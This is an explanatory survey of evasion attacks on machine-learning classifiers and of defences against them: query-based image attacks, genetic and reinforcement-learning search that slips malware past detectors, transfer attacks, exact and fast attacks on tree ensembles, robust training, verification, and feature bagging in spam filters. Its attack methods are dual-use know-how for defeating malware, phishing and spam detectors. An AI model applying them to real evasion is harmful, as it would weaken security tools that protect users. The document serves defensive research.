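Suppose the image has two pixels and the evading region lies directly to the right of x, in the direction (1, 0). Queries in the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) land in the region and return +1, while queries in the directions (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6) land outside it and return −1. Multiplying each direction by its answer and averaging the results gives an estimate of (0.7, −0.1), which is about 8 degrees off after four queries. Real images have thousands of pixel values and need many more queries.

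In practice x lies slightly to one side of the boundary, which makes one answer more common than the other. HopSkipJump corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each φ_b. Each round of the attack then runs as follows:

1. Binary search along the line from the current mislabelled image to the original finds the boundary.
2. Random queries around that point give the estimate v.
3. The attack steps along v into the mislabelled region. In round t, it first tries a step equal to the distance from the original divided by √t, and halves it until the classifier mislabels the result.

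Round t uses about 100√t random queries, so ten rounds take about 2,250 plus those for the binary searches. Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 small colour images from CIFAR-10 and 100 larger photographs from ImageNet. The table gives the median L2 distance from the original, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
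|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.56 is an average change of less than 3/255 per pixel value. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder, and on ImageNet the median distance for such attacks was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. But on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed only 5,000 to 10,000 queries to match a strong attack with full access to the network.

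### Genetic search on files that must still work

Biggio and colleagues kept their altered PDF files working by only adding keywords. In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) also allowed deletions and replacements, and tested whether each altered file still worked.

Xu and colleagues attacked two detectors that return scores. PDFrate is a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees trained on random subsets of the data and features. Hidost is Šrndić and Laskov's RBF SVM. Xu's team selected 500 malicious files that both detectors flagged and whose network activity the team could reproduce in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine. This selection makes Hidost look better than it was, because it had missed nearly two thirds of the 1,384 working samples before the attack.

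Each search begins with 48 randomly altered copies of a file. For PDFrate, which flags scores above 0.5, a copy's fitness is 0.5 minus its score if the sandbox still records the original behaviour. A copy that loses this behaviour gets the lowest possible fitness, and the search replaces it with a working one. The search then randomly alters the fittest copies again, for up to 20 generations, so it tests at most about 960 variants. It also reuses sequences of changes that worked on earlier files.

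The search evaded both detectors with all 500 files. For PDFrate, it took about a week on one desktop computer and found 72 effective sequences of changes. One sequence with a single change worked on 155 files, while the longest had 354 changes. In one case, adding harmless pages changed the page count, the file size and many other features at once, and the score fell from 0.998 to 0.43.

Without the sandbox, the search would favour broken files, because the easiest way to make a malicious file look harmless is to destroy its malicious code. Xu and colleagues also tried faster tools that detect malicious code without running the file, but these accepted many files in which the code no longer worked.

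The attack in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (Dang et al., 2017) does not need the detector's scores. It applies changes to a file and counts how many it takes before the detector's label flips and how many before the file stops working. A hill-climbing search uses these two counts to measure its progress. The attack evaded PDFrate and Hidost with every file in the test and outperformed earlier attacks that used scores.

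### Learning which changes work

A genetic search starts over with each new file, apart from the sequences it reuses. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) instead trained a program to choose changes for files it had never seen. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and reward. The program modified Windows malware, was given only the detector's label, and received a reward of 10 for an evasion and 0 otherwise. It could make up to 10 changes per file and 50,000 over all of training. The detector was a boosted ensemble of decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

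Anderson and colleagues trained a separate program on each of four collections of malware and tested it on 200 new files, alongside a program that chose changes at random:

| Malware | Evasion rate, trained program | Evasion rate, random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed samples | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

With 200 files, a gap of one to three percentage points is at most six files, so training had little or no effect. The evasion rates may also be too high. The search did not test files in a sandbox because the changes were supposed to preserve the programs' behaviour, but when Anderson and colleagues ran ten of the evading files, two did not work.

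Retraining the detector on evasive ransomware lowered the evasion rate from 12 to 8 percent. But the software that modified the files left recognisable traces in them, and Anderson and colleagues warn that a retrained detector may learn to detect those traces instead of malware.

### Attacking a surrogate

They also submitted the altered files to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus engines. For the mixed samples, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26, although the attack had never queried those engines. This carry-over to other detectors is called transfer. Attackers who cannot query their target depend on it, as did the surrogate attacks on PDF detectors by Biggio and colleagues.

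Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived what makes an attack transfer. Suppose an attacker has an L2 budget B and moves a malicious input straight down the surrogate's gradient. If the target's score is roughly linear over that distance, it falls by about

B · ‖∇g(x₀)‖ · cos θ,

where ∇g is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of ∇g measures how sensitive the target is to changes in its input, and no choice of surrogate affects it. The cosine measures how well the gradients align. With a budget of 2, a gradient of length 3 and a cosine of 0.5, the score falls by 3, compared with 6 for an attacker who knows the target's gradient.

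A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data. If the loss varies a lot, the search may end in a local minimum that exists only in that surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues tested these factors on images of the digits 8 and 9, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. They trained each type of classifier with weak and with strong regularisation, which penalises complex models. In an SVM, a small C means strong regularisation. Strongly regularised classifiers were harder to evade than weakly regularised ones of the same type, and they generally made better surrogates. Attacks transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the data. Alignment also predicted success, but an attacker cannot measure it without access to the target, so the practical choice is a simple surrogate.

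Transfer attacks also work on random forests, which have no gradient. Small L2 changes to the digits fooled forests easily because they alter nearly every pixel and so cross some threshold in almost every tree. Forests held up much better on Android malware, where the attacker could only add up to 30 features.

For poisoning, the same derivation applies to the target's loss on validation data, but the best choice of surrogate differs. The best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target, because alignment mattered more than a stable loss. Poison computed on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poison computed on the target itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss let the search avoid poor local optima. Random forests were fairly resistant to transferred poison, as were neural networks when the surrogate was a simple linear model. Demontis and colleagues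 suggest that such flexible models can fit the planted points without changing how they classify the rest.

### Can a defender limit queries?

Online services often cap the number of queries. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, 1,000 queries take about half a minute and 20,000 take 11 minutes, so the cap would hardly slow an attack on a single image. It would matter more to someone who wants thousands of evasions or uses an inefficient search. At the same rate, the longest spam attack in Lowd and Meek's test would take 60 hours.

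Chen and colleagues note that a service might also treat many similar queries in a short time as fraud. HopSkipJump is vulnerable to this because it sends at least a hundred nearly identical images each round. Nelson and colleagues note that a defender could easily guess the attacker's intentions from their own search, because every query starts from the input that the attacker wants to disguise. A defender who counts queries per account would still miss an attacker who spreads them over many accounts.

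The defender can also return only labels, without scores, but the attack by Dang and colleagues succeeded without scores. None of these measures affects an attacker who has a copy of the detector, as Xu and colleagues did, or who works entirely on a surrogate. Against a surrogate attack, the defender can only make the target less sensitive to changes in its input.

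## How are tree ensembles evaded?

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and each comparison decides which branch to follow. The path ends at a *leaf*, which holds a number. An ensemble's score g(x) is the sum or average of the numbers at the leaves x reaches, one in each tree.

An ensemble of two one-split trees shows why this score has no useful gradient. Tree A gives −2 if x₁ is below 3 and +2 otherwise. Tree B gives −1 if x₂ is below 5 and +1 otherwise. The thresholds cut the plane into four boxes, and the score is constant inside each:

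| | x₂ below 5 | x₂ at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below 3 | −3 | −1 |
| x₁ at least 3 | 1 | 3 |

A malicious input at (4.5, 6) scores 3. A small step in any direction leaves the score at 3, so the gradient is zero. The nearest threshold is x₂ = 5, one unit away, but crossing it only lowers the score to 1, which still counts as malicious. Crossing x₁ = 3, which is 1.5 units away, lowers the score to −1 and evades the ensemble. Crossing the nearest threshold is therefore not enough here, and a real ensemble has thousands of thresholds that can be crossed in different combinations.

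Jumps in the score are another cause of the false security called gradient masking. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a detector of phishing web addresses they had trained with XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. They averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Under ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from queries, the average was 98.0 percent, close to the 98.1 percent on clean data. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, the average was 36.2 percent. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps made no difference.

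Random search and the genetic search of Xu and colleagues can find evasions, but they can't determine how close the nearest one is. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) proved that finding the nearest evasion is hard in general and gave an exact method that often works in practice.

### Why the problem is hard

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "u or not-v or w", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

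Any such formula can be turned into a tree ensemble. Each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true", and each of the m clauses becomes a tree with three levels. In each tree, the leaf for the one combination of three values that makes the clause false holds +m, and every other leaf holds −1. If an input satisfies all the clauses, the score is −m. If it violates at least one, the score is at least m − (m − 1) = 1. An input with a negative score therefore exists only if the formula can be satisfied.

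Even finding any input that a tree ensemble gives the desired label, at whatever distance from the original, is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, so the ensembles that training algorithms produce may be much easier to attack.

### Evasion as an integer program

Kantchelian's exact attack translates the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the two-tree example, it has these parts:

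- *Predicate variables* record the result of each comparison. Here p₁ is 1 if x₁ < 3 and p₂ is 1 if x₂ < 5, and otherwise they are 0.
- *Leaf variables* record which leaf is active. Tree A has a₁ for the leaf −2 and a₂ for +2, and tree B has b₁ for −1 and b₂ for +1.
- *Consistency constraints* make these variables agree. Each tree has one active leaf, so a₁ + a₂ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ = 1, and that leaf must match the comparison, so a₁ = p₁ and b₁ = p₂.
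- The *mislabel constraint* requires the score to have the other sign: −2a₁ + 2a₂ − b₁ + b₂ < 0.
- The *objective* is the distance from (4.5, 6). In L1 distance, it is 1.5p₁ + p₂.

The solution is p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, at a distance of just over 1.5, because x₁ must end up strictly below 3.

Larger ensembles need two more kinds of constraint. If one tree tests x₁ < 3 and another tests x₁ < 4, the first cannot be true while the second is false, so the program requires p ≤ p′ for that pair. In a deeper tree, a comparison below the root matters only if the active leaf lies beneath it. The program therefore requires

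(sum of leaf variables on the "true" side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of leaf variables on the "false" side).

The objective can also measure other distances. The thresholds divide each feature's range into intervals, and the smallest change that moves a feature into an interval stops just inside the nearer edge, so the program can express the L0 distance, the L1 distance or the square of the L2 distance as a weighted sum of predicate variables. For L∞, it minimises one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to each feature. Further constraints can exclude impossible inputs, such as a file that has two types at once.

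When the solver finishes, it has found the nearest evasion. If that evasion lies outside the budget, the result is a certificate.

### A faster search for few changes

The solver can be very slow on large ensembles, so Kantchelian and colleagues also devised a greedy search for the L0 distance. It repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest toward the other label, until the label flips.

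The difficulty is finding that feature quickly. An ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 15,000 thresholds. Trying a change across each one and recomputing the score would take up to 15 million tree evaluations per step. *Symbolic prediction* goes through each tree once, following only the branches that the input could reach with at most one changed feature. At each leaf, it records the feature, the interval of values that leads there and the resulting change in the tree's output. Adding up these output changes across the trees gives the best single-feature change. The search visits at most 31,000 nodes.

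In the two-tree example, the list has two entries. Moving x₁ below 3 changes the score by −4, and moving x₂ below 5 changes it by −2. The search picks x₁ and succeeds in one step. On larger ensembles, it may miss the smallest set of changes, because the change with the largest immediate effect may not belong to that set.

### The digit benchmark

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven classifiers that separate handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. They trained on 11,876 images, tested on 1,990, and attacked 100 images that all the classifiers labelled correctly. The boosted trees mislabelled 0.25 percent of the test images and the random forest 0.20 percent. An RBF SVM, a neural network and an ensemble of linear classifiers were equally accurate, while two linear models mislabelled 1.5 percent.

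The two tree ensembles could be evaded with the smallest changes under all four distances (L0, L1, L2 and L∞). The RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest to evade, but its distances may be overestimates because they came from a greedy search and gradient descent, which often stalls on narrow kernels. The linear models and the ensemble of linear classifiers were also harder to evade than the trees, and their distances are exact because the solver found the nearest evasions.

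The changes were also small in absolute terms. In *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees on the same digits with the same number of trees, depth and learning rate. The exact attack evaded them with an average L∞ change of 0.064, so the largest change to any pixel averaged about 6 percent of the pixel's range.

### Adversarial boosting

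Because boosting adds trees one at a time, the defender can respond to attacks during training. In *adversarial boosting*, Kantchelian and colleagues used the greedy search before each new tree to change up to 28 pixels in a copy of each training image. They added the altered copies to the training set with their correct labels, trained the next tree and then discarded the copies. Training used more than 11 million altered images across 1,000 rounds, but the training set never held more than 24,000 images at once.

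The defence did not reduce accuracy. Test error fell from 0.25 to 0.20 percent, a difference of one image, although the trees had to be deeper (6 levels instead of 4). Measured by L0 distance, the hardened ensemble overtook the RBF SVM as the most robust model in the benchmark. The exact solver had not finished after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasion found within an hour. A closer one may exist, which makes the size of the gain uncertain.

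The hardened ensemble was also easier to evade than the original in L1, L2 and L∞ distance. It had learned to withstand large changes to a few pixels but had become more sensitive to small changes to many. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method failed to improve robustness in these distances because the first trees are never trained on the attacks generated later, yet remain in the final ensemble as weak points.

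Rajhans and Khawarev avoided this problem by retraining whole ensembles on data that included examples from Square Attack. For the XGBoost phishing detector, average accuracy under the same attack rose from 37.2 to 75.5 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. For a random forest on the same data, accuracy under attack fell from 76.9 to 72.0 percent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points. These are single training runs, and the gains might shrink under an attack designed for the retrained ensemble.

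### Faster attacks

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) searches over boxes instead of points. Every input in a box reaches the same leaf in each tree, so a list of leaves identifies the box. The attack starts from an input that the ensemble already mislabels. It then swaps one tree's leaf at a time, keeping the swap that brings the box closest to the original input without restoring the correct label.

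In the two-tree example, the attack might start from (2, 4), which scores −3. The point in its box nearest to (4.5, 6) is just inside the corner (3, 5), at an L1 distance of 2.5. Swapping tree B's leaf moves the attack to the box with x₁ below 3 and x₂ at least 5, which still evades and is 1.5 away. Swapping tree A's leaf as well would restore the malicious label, so the search stops in this box, which contains the nearest evasion.

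Zhang and colleagues compared this attack with the exact solver on ordinary boosted trees, measuring L∞ distance:

| Data | Exact solver, time per input | Leaf search, time per input | Leaf search distance ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 375 seconds | 0.24 seconds | 2.07 |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothes | 15 minutes | 0.37 seconds | 2.15 |
| covtype, types of forest | 10 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 1.14 |
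| HIGGS, particle physics | 52 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 1.00 |

On the ten digits, HopSkipJump made changes 8.4 times as large as the minimum needed for evasion. Its small random steps work better on a smooth boundary than on one made of corners.

An evaluator often has to attack thousands of inputs, and searching for each attack from scratch wastes effort. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, found that attacks on the same ensemble keep changing the same few features. On two data sets where they counted the changes, fewer than 10 percent of the features were changed in more than 5 percent of the evasions.

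They therefore attack a few hundred inputs first, rank the features by how often they change, and keep a subset averaging 19 percent of them. Holding the other features fixed makes many branches unreachable, and removing these branches shrinks the problem. This made attacks 7.7 times as fast on average and up to 35 times as fast, but missed an average of 6.4 percent of the evasions the full search found. A mixed version runs the full search whenever the reduced one fails, so it keeps the full search's guarantee. With the exact solver on XGBoost ensembles, it was 1.6 to 5.5 times as fast as the full search.

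Random forests took longer to attack than boosted trees. On six of the ten data sets, the full exact search for random forests reached its six-hour limit before covering all 10,000 inputs. But a slow search doesn't mean that the evading inputs are far from the original ones.

Attacks also concentrate on a few features when changes have realistic costs. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) compares logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees. The median cost of evasion was 2 for all four, where the lowest-cost changes to a single feature cost 1. In this test, the choice of classifier mattered less than whether the attacker could change a few influential features at low cost.

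### Choosing splits that are hard to cross

A defender can also change how each tree chooses its thresholds. Ordinary training picks the split that best separates the classes, even if many training points lie close to the threshold. Chen and colleagues assume that an attacker can move every point by up to ε in each feature, and pick the split that works best under the worst such moves.

In one example with ten points, a horizontal split labels eight correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker could make every label wrong. A vertical split labels only seven correctly, but an attacker cannot change that number.

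An attacker can push points within ε of a split's threshold to either side, and finding the worst arrangement is a hard integer problem. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check only four arrangements: no points move, all the nearby points go left, all go right, or they swap sides. They take the lowest of the four scores as the split's value.

They then measured the nearest evasions with the exact attack:

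| Data | Accuracy, ordinary → robust | Average smallest L∞ change, ordinary → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% → 99.7% | 0.064 → 0.315 |
| Breast cancer | 96.4% → 97.8% | 0.201 → 0.406 |
| Diabetes | 77.3% → 78.6% | 0.047 → 0.114 |
| cod-rna, RNA sequences | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.034 → 0.054 |

The accuracy gains on the two medical data sets amount to about two patients each. The loss on cod-rna is more reliable, since its test set has more than 270,000 examples. On HIGGS, accuracy fell from 76.0 to 70.9 percent. Robust splits reduce accuracy only a little when the classes lie far apart, as with dark and light pixels, but a lot when small differences in a feature help tell the classes apart.

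Unlike adversarial boosting, this defence also helped against attacks measured by a distance it was not designed for. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the digits 2 and 6, the smallest L2 change needed to evade the ensemble averaged 0.183 for ordinary ensembles and 0.762 for robust ones.

### Ensembles that are easy to verify

Robust training doesn't make certificates easier to compute. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the 2s and 6s, the exact solver took about 29 seconds per image for the ordinary ensemble and 177 seconds for the robust one. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) restricts the ensemble so that verification is fast.

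Verification is hard because attacks on different trees can conflict. Suppose a feature has the value 11 and the attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree gives the wrong label if the value drops to 10 or below, and another does if it rises above 12. The attacker can fool either tree but not both at once, so a verifier cannot simply count the vulnerable trees.

Calzavara's team removes such conflicts by requiring that, for each feature, thresholds in different trees lie more than twice the attacker's budget apart. An attacker can then use any one feature against at most one tree. The verifier finds the smallest perturbation that fools each tree, then combines these perturbations, smallest first, until they fool a majority of the trees. If perturbations of size 0.4 and 0.9 fool two of three trees, fooling both takes a perturbation of 0.9 in L∞ distance and 1.3 in L1 distance. An attacker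 with a budget of 1 therefore succeeds under L∞ but not under L1.

Ordinary forests almost never meet this condition, because their trees reuse the same thresholds on the most informative features. Calzavara and colleagues therefore train a forest, select trees with few conflicts and push the remaining conflicting thresholds apart. For large ensembles, they also divide the features into separate groups and train some of the trees on each group.

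They measured robustness as the share of test inputs that the ensemble labels correctly and that no attack within the budget can change. These are the results for 101 trees at the largest L∞ budget tested:

| Data | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary → restricted | Robustness, ordinary → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.015 | 99% → 99% | 62–72% → 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.015 | 96% → 92% | 50–52% → 89% |
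| REWEMA, malware | 0.015 | 98% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Webspam | 0.0006 | 94% → 85% | 81% → 82% |

The ranges appear where the verifier for ordinary forests could not decide every case. On the digits, it left 166 images undecided with ten minutes for each. The verifier for restricted ensembles decided the whole test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds.

The restricted ensemble lost more accuracy on the two security data sets. On Webspam, it lost nine percentage points and gained one point of robustness. The budgets are also small. A budget of 0.015 is about a twentieth of the average change needed to evade Chen's robust ensemble on the same digits. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the approach from majority votes to boosted trees and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on public data sets.

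### When the attacker cannot change every feature

In the digit tests, the attacker could change every pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) applied the exact attack to detectors of malicious network traffic, where the attacker controlled only 42 of 82 features. For example, the attacker could change the size and timing of their own packets but not the server's replies. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of benign traffic.

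At a budget of 0.2, which lets the attacker roughly double a typical feature, the solver proved that the random forest would still detect at least 99.8 percent of the attack records. For XGBoost, the figure rounded to 100 percent. At a budget of 0.5, which allows roughly a fivefold change, the figures were at least 98.8 percent for the random forest and 99.3 percent for XGBoost. A query-based attack with the same budget cut a convolutional neural network's detection rate to 18.7 percent.

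Zaro suggests, but did not test, that the trees rely heavily on features the attacker cannot control. Results from *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fit this explanation. There, the attacker could change every feature, and on data from the same traffic collection, an optimised attack evaded XGBoost up to 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise of the same size. On traffic from internet-connected devices, the attack succeeded 64.7 percent of the time at a budget of 0.5, compared with 26.1 percent for noise. The two studies prepared their data differently, so the comparison between them is only suggestive. Some of the altered records also may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

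Even an exact certificate covers only small changes to attacks that the detector already recognises. Zaro tested the detectors on six families of attacks, leaving each family out of training before testing on it. The average detection rate was 76.2 percent for the random forest and 40.2 percent for XGBoost.

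## Does feature bagging make a linear classifier harder to evade?

An attacker who can change only a few features of a malicious input will start with the ones that have the heaviest weights. If a classifier spreads its weight evenly, each change achieves less and the attacker needs more of them. Feature bagging, which trains each member of an ensemble on a random subset of the features, may even out the weights and so should make evasion harder. The benefit of even weights follows from arithmetic, but experiments are needed to show whether feature bagging evens the weights enough to matter.

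### How far a few changes can move a linear score

Suppose an attacker moves an input x to x′, at an L1 distance of ε. The score of a linear classifier then falls by

g(x) − g(x′) = w·(x − x′) ≤ ε · maxⱼ |wⱼ|.

The attacker reaches this limit by spending the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. A Boolean feature, which is either present or absent, can flip only once, so k flips lower the score by at most

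|w₍₁₎| + |w₍₂₎| + … + |w₍ₖ₎|,

where the weights run from heaviest to lightest. The attacker may fall short of this, because removing a feature helps only if its weight is positive and adding one helps only if its weight is negative.

For example, take two spam filters that each look for five words and have b = −5. The first has weights (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the second has (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). A spam message containing all five words scores 5 on both. On the first filter, removing the first word lowers the score to −1, so the message evades the filter. On the second filter, the score falls to 3, then 1, then −1, so the spammer has to remove three words.

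How hard a linear classifier is to evade depends on each feature's share of the total weight. Dividing the first filter's weights and b by three lowers its heaviest weight to 2, but all its predictions stay the same and one change still evades it.

Spreading the weights evenly also protects against only some attackers. If an attacker can move every feature by up to δ, the sum of the absolute weights determines how far the score can move, as in the certificate for linear SVMs, and that sum is 10 for both filters. (Each distance has a matching measure of the weights, called its *dual norm*: the largest absolute weight for L1, the sum of the absolute weights for L∞, and the ordinary length of w for L2.) An attacker who removes one word at random lowers the score by 2 on average for both filters.

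### From undertrained weights to evasion

The idea of spreading weights by splitting up the features came from work on features that go missing by accident, not from security. In *Feature Bagging* (2005), Sutton, Sindelar and McCallum describe a neural network that learned to steer a vehicle along a dirt road by using a ditch that was always on the right. When the vehicle turned around, the ditch was on the left and the network swerved across the road. The network could detect the edges of the road, but it had never learned to use them because the ditch had been such a good guide in training. Sutton and colleagues call this problem *weight undertraining*.

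They reproduced it with logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The label depended on ten weak features, and an eleventh feature was a noisy copy of their sum. The more informative they made the eleventh feature, the more accuracy fell when they removed it at test time, although the ten weak features still held the same information.

To remedy this, they trained separate models on different groups of features and averaged them. This raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 85.45 to 86.61 percent for finding names in news reports and from 94.34 to 94.77 percent for finding noun phrases. They used only two groups of features, chosen by hand, and did not test the models against an adversary.

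Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, applied the idea to spam filtering. One of their methods trains many linear classifiers on random subsets of the features and averages their scores. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, pointed out that this is nearly the same as feature bagging. They asked whether it evens out the weights, and whether ordinary bagging does too.

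### Why averaging might even the weights

If an ensemble has L linear members, and each member gives a weight of zero to the features it was not trained on, the average score is

(1/L) Σⱼ (wʲ·x + bʲ) = w̄·x + b̄,

where w̄ and b̄ are the averages of the members' weights and thresholds. The ensemble is therefore a single linear classifier. It takes L rounds of training, but in use it costs no more than one member. (This does not hold for an ensemble that counts votes.)

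To see how the average can be more even, suppose each of the five words has a 50 percent chance of being in any member's subset. The strong word gets a weight of 6 in every member that has it. A weak word gets a weight of 1 in members that also have the strong word, and 3 in members that don't. Half the members lack the strong word, so its average weight is 3. Each weak word is missing from half the members and its weight averages 2 in the rest, so its overall average is 1. The ensemble's weights are (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), and the strong word's share of the total has fallen from 60 to 43 percent.

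This works only because the weak words gain weight when the strong one is missing. If they had a weight of 1 in every member that includes them, the averages would be (3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is the original classifier with every weight halved.

### The spam experiments

Biggio and colleagues used the TREC 2007 collection of 75,419 emails, about two thirds of them spam, and built two kinds of filter. The first kind checked each email for 20,000 words. They trained it on the first 20,000 emails to arrive and tested it on the next 20,000.

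The second kind set the weights for SpamAssassin, a filter that runs several hundred yes/no tests on each email and adds up the weights of those that fire. SpamAssassin includes a text classifier, which the researchers trained on the first 10,000 emails. They used the next 20,000 to learn weights for 549 tests and another 20,000 to evaluate the result. They also tried SpamAssassin's default weights, which its developers adjust by hand because they don't consider learned weights reliable enough.

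For each kind of filter, they compared a single linear SVM and a single logistic regression with ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 members. Feature bagging gave each member 30, 50 or 80 percent of the features, and bagging gave each member a resample 30, 50 or 100 percent as large as the training set. They repeated each ensemble experiment five times.

They measured evenness with

E = 2/(n − 1) · [n − Σₖ F(k)],

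where n is the number of features and F(k) is the share of the total absolute weight held by the k heaviest. E is 0 if one feature holds all the weight and 1 if all weights are equal. The weights (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) have an E of 0.5, and averaging them to (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) raises it to 0.71.

In the worst-case attack, the spammer knows the classifier's weights. Starting with the most heavily weighted feature, the spammer flips each feature whose change lowers the score, until the budget runs out. The table gives the range of results across ensemble settings. "Detection" is the average share of spam caught as the false alarm rate goes from 0 to 10 percent.

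| Filter | Training | Evenness E | Detection without attack | Under the worst-case attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | Single | 0.31 | 99.4% | (baseline) |
| | Feature bagging | 0.26–0.34 | 99.6% | Slightly better, except with 5 members |
| | Bagging | 0.33–0.35 | 99.6–99.7% | Better |
| Words, SVM | Single | 0.23 | 99.3% | (baseline) |
| | Feature bagging | 0.19–0.25 | 99.2–99.4% | Never better |
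| | Bagging | 0.25–0.27 | 99.5–99.7% | Better |
| SpamAssassin, logistic regression | Single | 0.20 | 98.4% | (baseline) |
| | Feature bagging | 0.21–0.29 | 97.1–98.3% | Almost always better |
| | Bagging | 0.19–0.21 | 97.7–98.3% | About the same |
| SpamAssassin, SVM | Single | 0.15 | 98.3% | (baseline) |
| | Feature bagging | 0.18–0.43 | 95.2–98.2% | Almost always better |
| | Bagging | 0.13–0.16 | 98.3–98.5% | About the same |
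| SpamAssassin | Default weights | 0.60 | 97.4% | Much better than either single classifier |

Feature bagging helped most with SpamAssassin. Biggio and colleagues suggest this is because only nine of its tests, the ones tied to its text classifier, separate spam from legitimate mail very well. A single classifier puts most of its weight on those nine, while ensemble members that lack some of them have to rely on the other tests. Ordinary bagging can't have this effect, because every member is trained on all the features. With SVMs as members, feature bagging did as well against large attacks as SpamAssassin's default weights, and sometimes better.

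The gain came with a lower detection rate when there was no attack. The most even SVM ensemble had 20 members, each with 30 percent of the tests, and an E of 0.43. Without an attack, it detected 96.8 percent of spam, compared with 98.3 percent for the single SVM, so it missed almost twice as much.

In the word filters, small ensembles with small subsets had less even weights than a single classifier, probably because some words were left out of every subset. If five members each use 30 percent of the words, a given word has a 17 percent chance of being in none of them, which makes its weight zero. With 20 members, the chance is below 0.1 percent.

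The larger SVM ensembles had slightly more even weights than the single SVM, yet they were no harder to evade. This is the clearest exception to the theory. The reason may be that E averages F(k) over all 20,000 words, while a spammer who changes 20 words exploits only the 20 heaviest. Evening out the thousands of light weights raises E without affecting that spammer.

Even where ensembles helped, they gave little protection against a well-informed spammer. By changing fewer than 20 words, the spammer could reduce detection to 80 percent for both single logistic regression filters and ensembles of them. The spammer's knowledge mattered more than the use of ensembles. With a partly scrambled ranking of the words, the spammer needed more than 60 changes to reduce detection by the same amount, and with a random ranking, more than 400.

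SpamAssassin's default weights did worse than the single trained classifiers against the random ranking. This fits the arithmetic above, where evenly spread weights gave no protection against a spammer who picks words at random.

### Do more classifiers mean more to evade?

A simpler argument for ensembles is that an attacker must fool several classifiers instead of one. Biggio and colleagues call this questionable. They cite 2009 work by Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju on biometric systems that check more than one trait, such as a face and a fingerprint. An impostor could get past these systems by faking just one trait.

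This can happen when a system averages scores. Suppose it accepts anyone whose average match is at least 0.5. An impostor whose face matches at 0.1 but whose fake fingerprint matches at 0.95 gets in with an average of 0.525. Likewise, if three spam filters give a message scores of 1, 1 and −3, the average is negative and the message gets through, although two filters flagged it. Counting votes among members trained on separate sets of features can provably prevent this, because each changed feature then affects only one vote.

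Averaging the linear classifiers in a feature-bagged ensemble gives a single linear classifier, so any protection against evasion has to come from its weights rather than from the number of classifiers an attacker must fool.

### Training for even weights directly

If even weights are the aim, a training algorithm can pursue them without an ensemble. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a linear classifier on the assumption that an adversary will delete up to K features from every example, setting them to zero. The adversary deletes the features that contribute most to the correct label, so the hinge loss becomes

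max(0, 1 − y·g(x) + s), where s is the sum of the K largest values of y·wⱼxⱼ.

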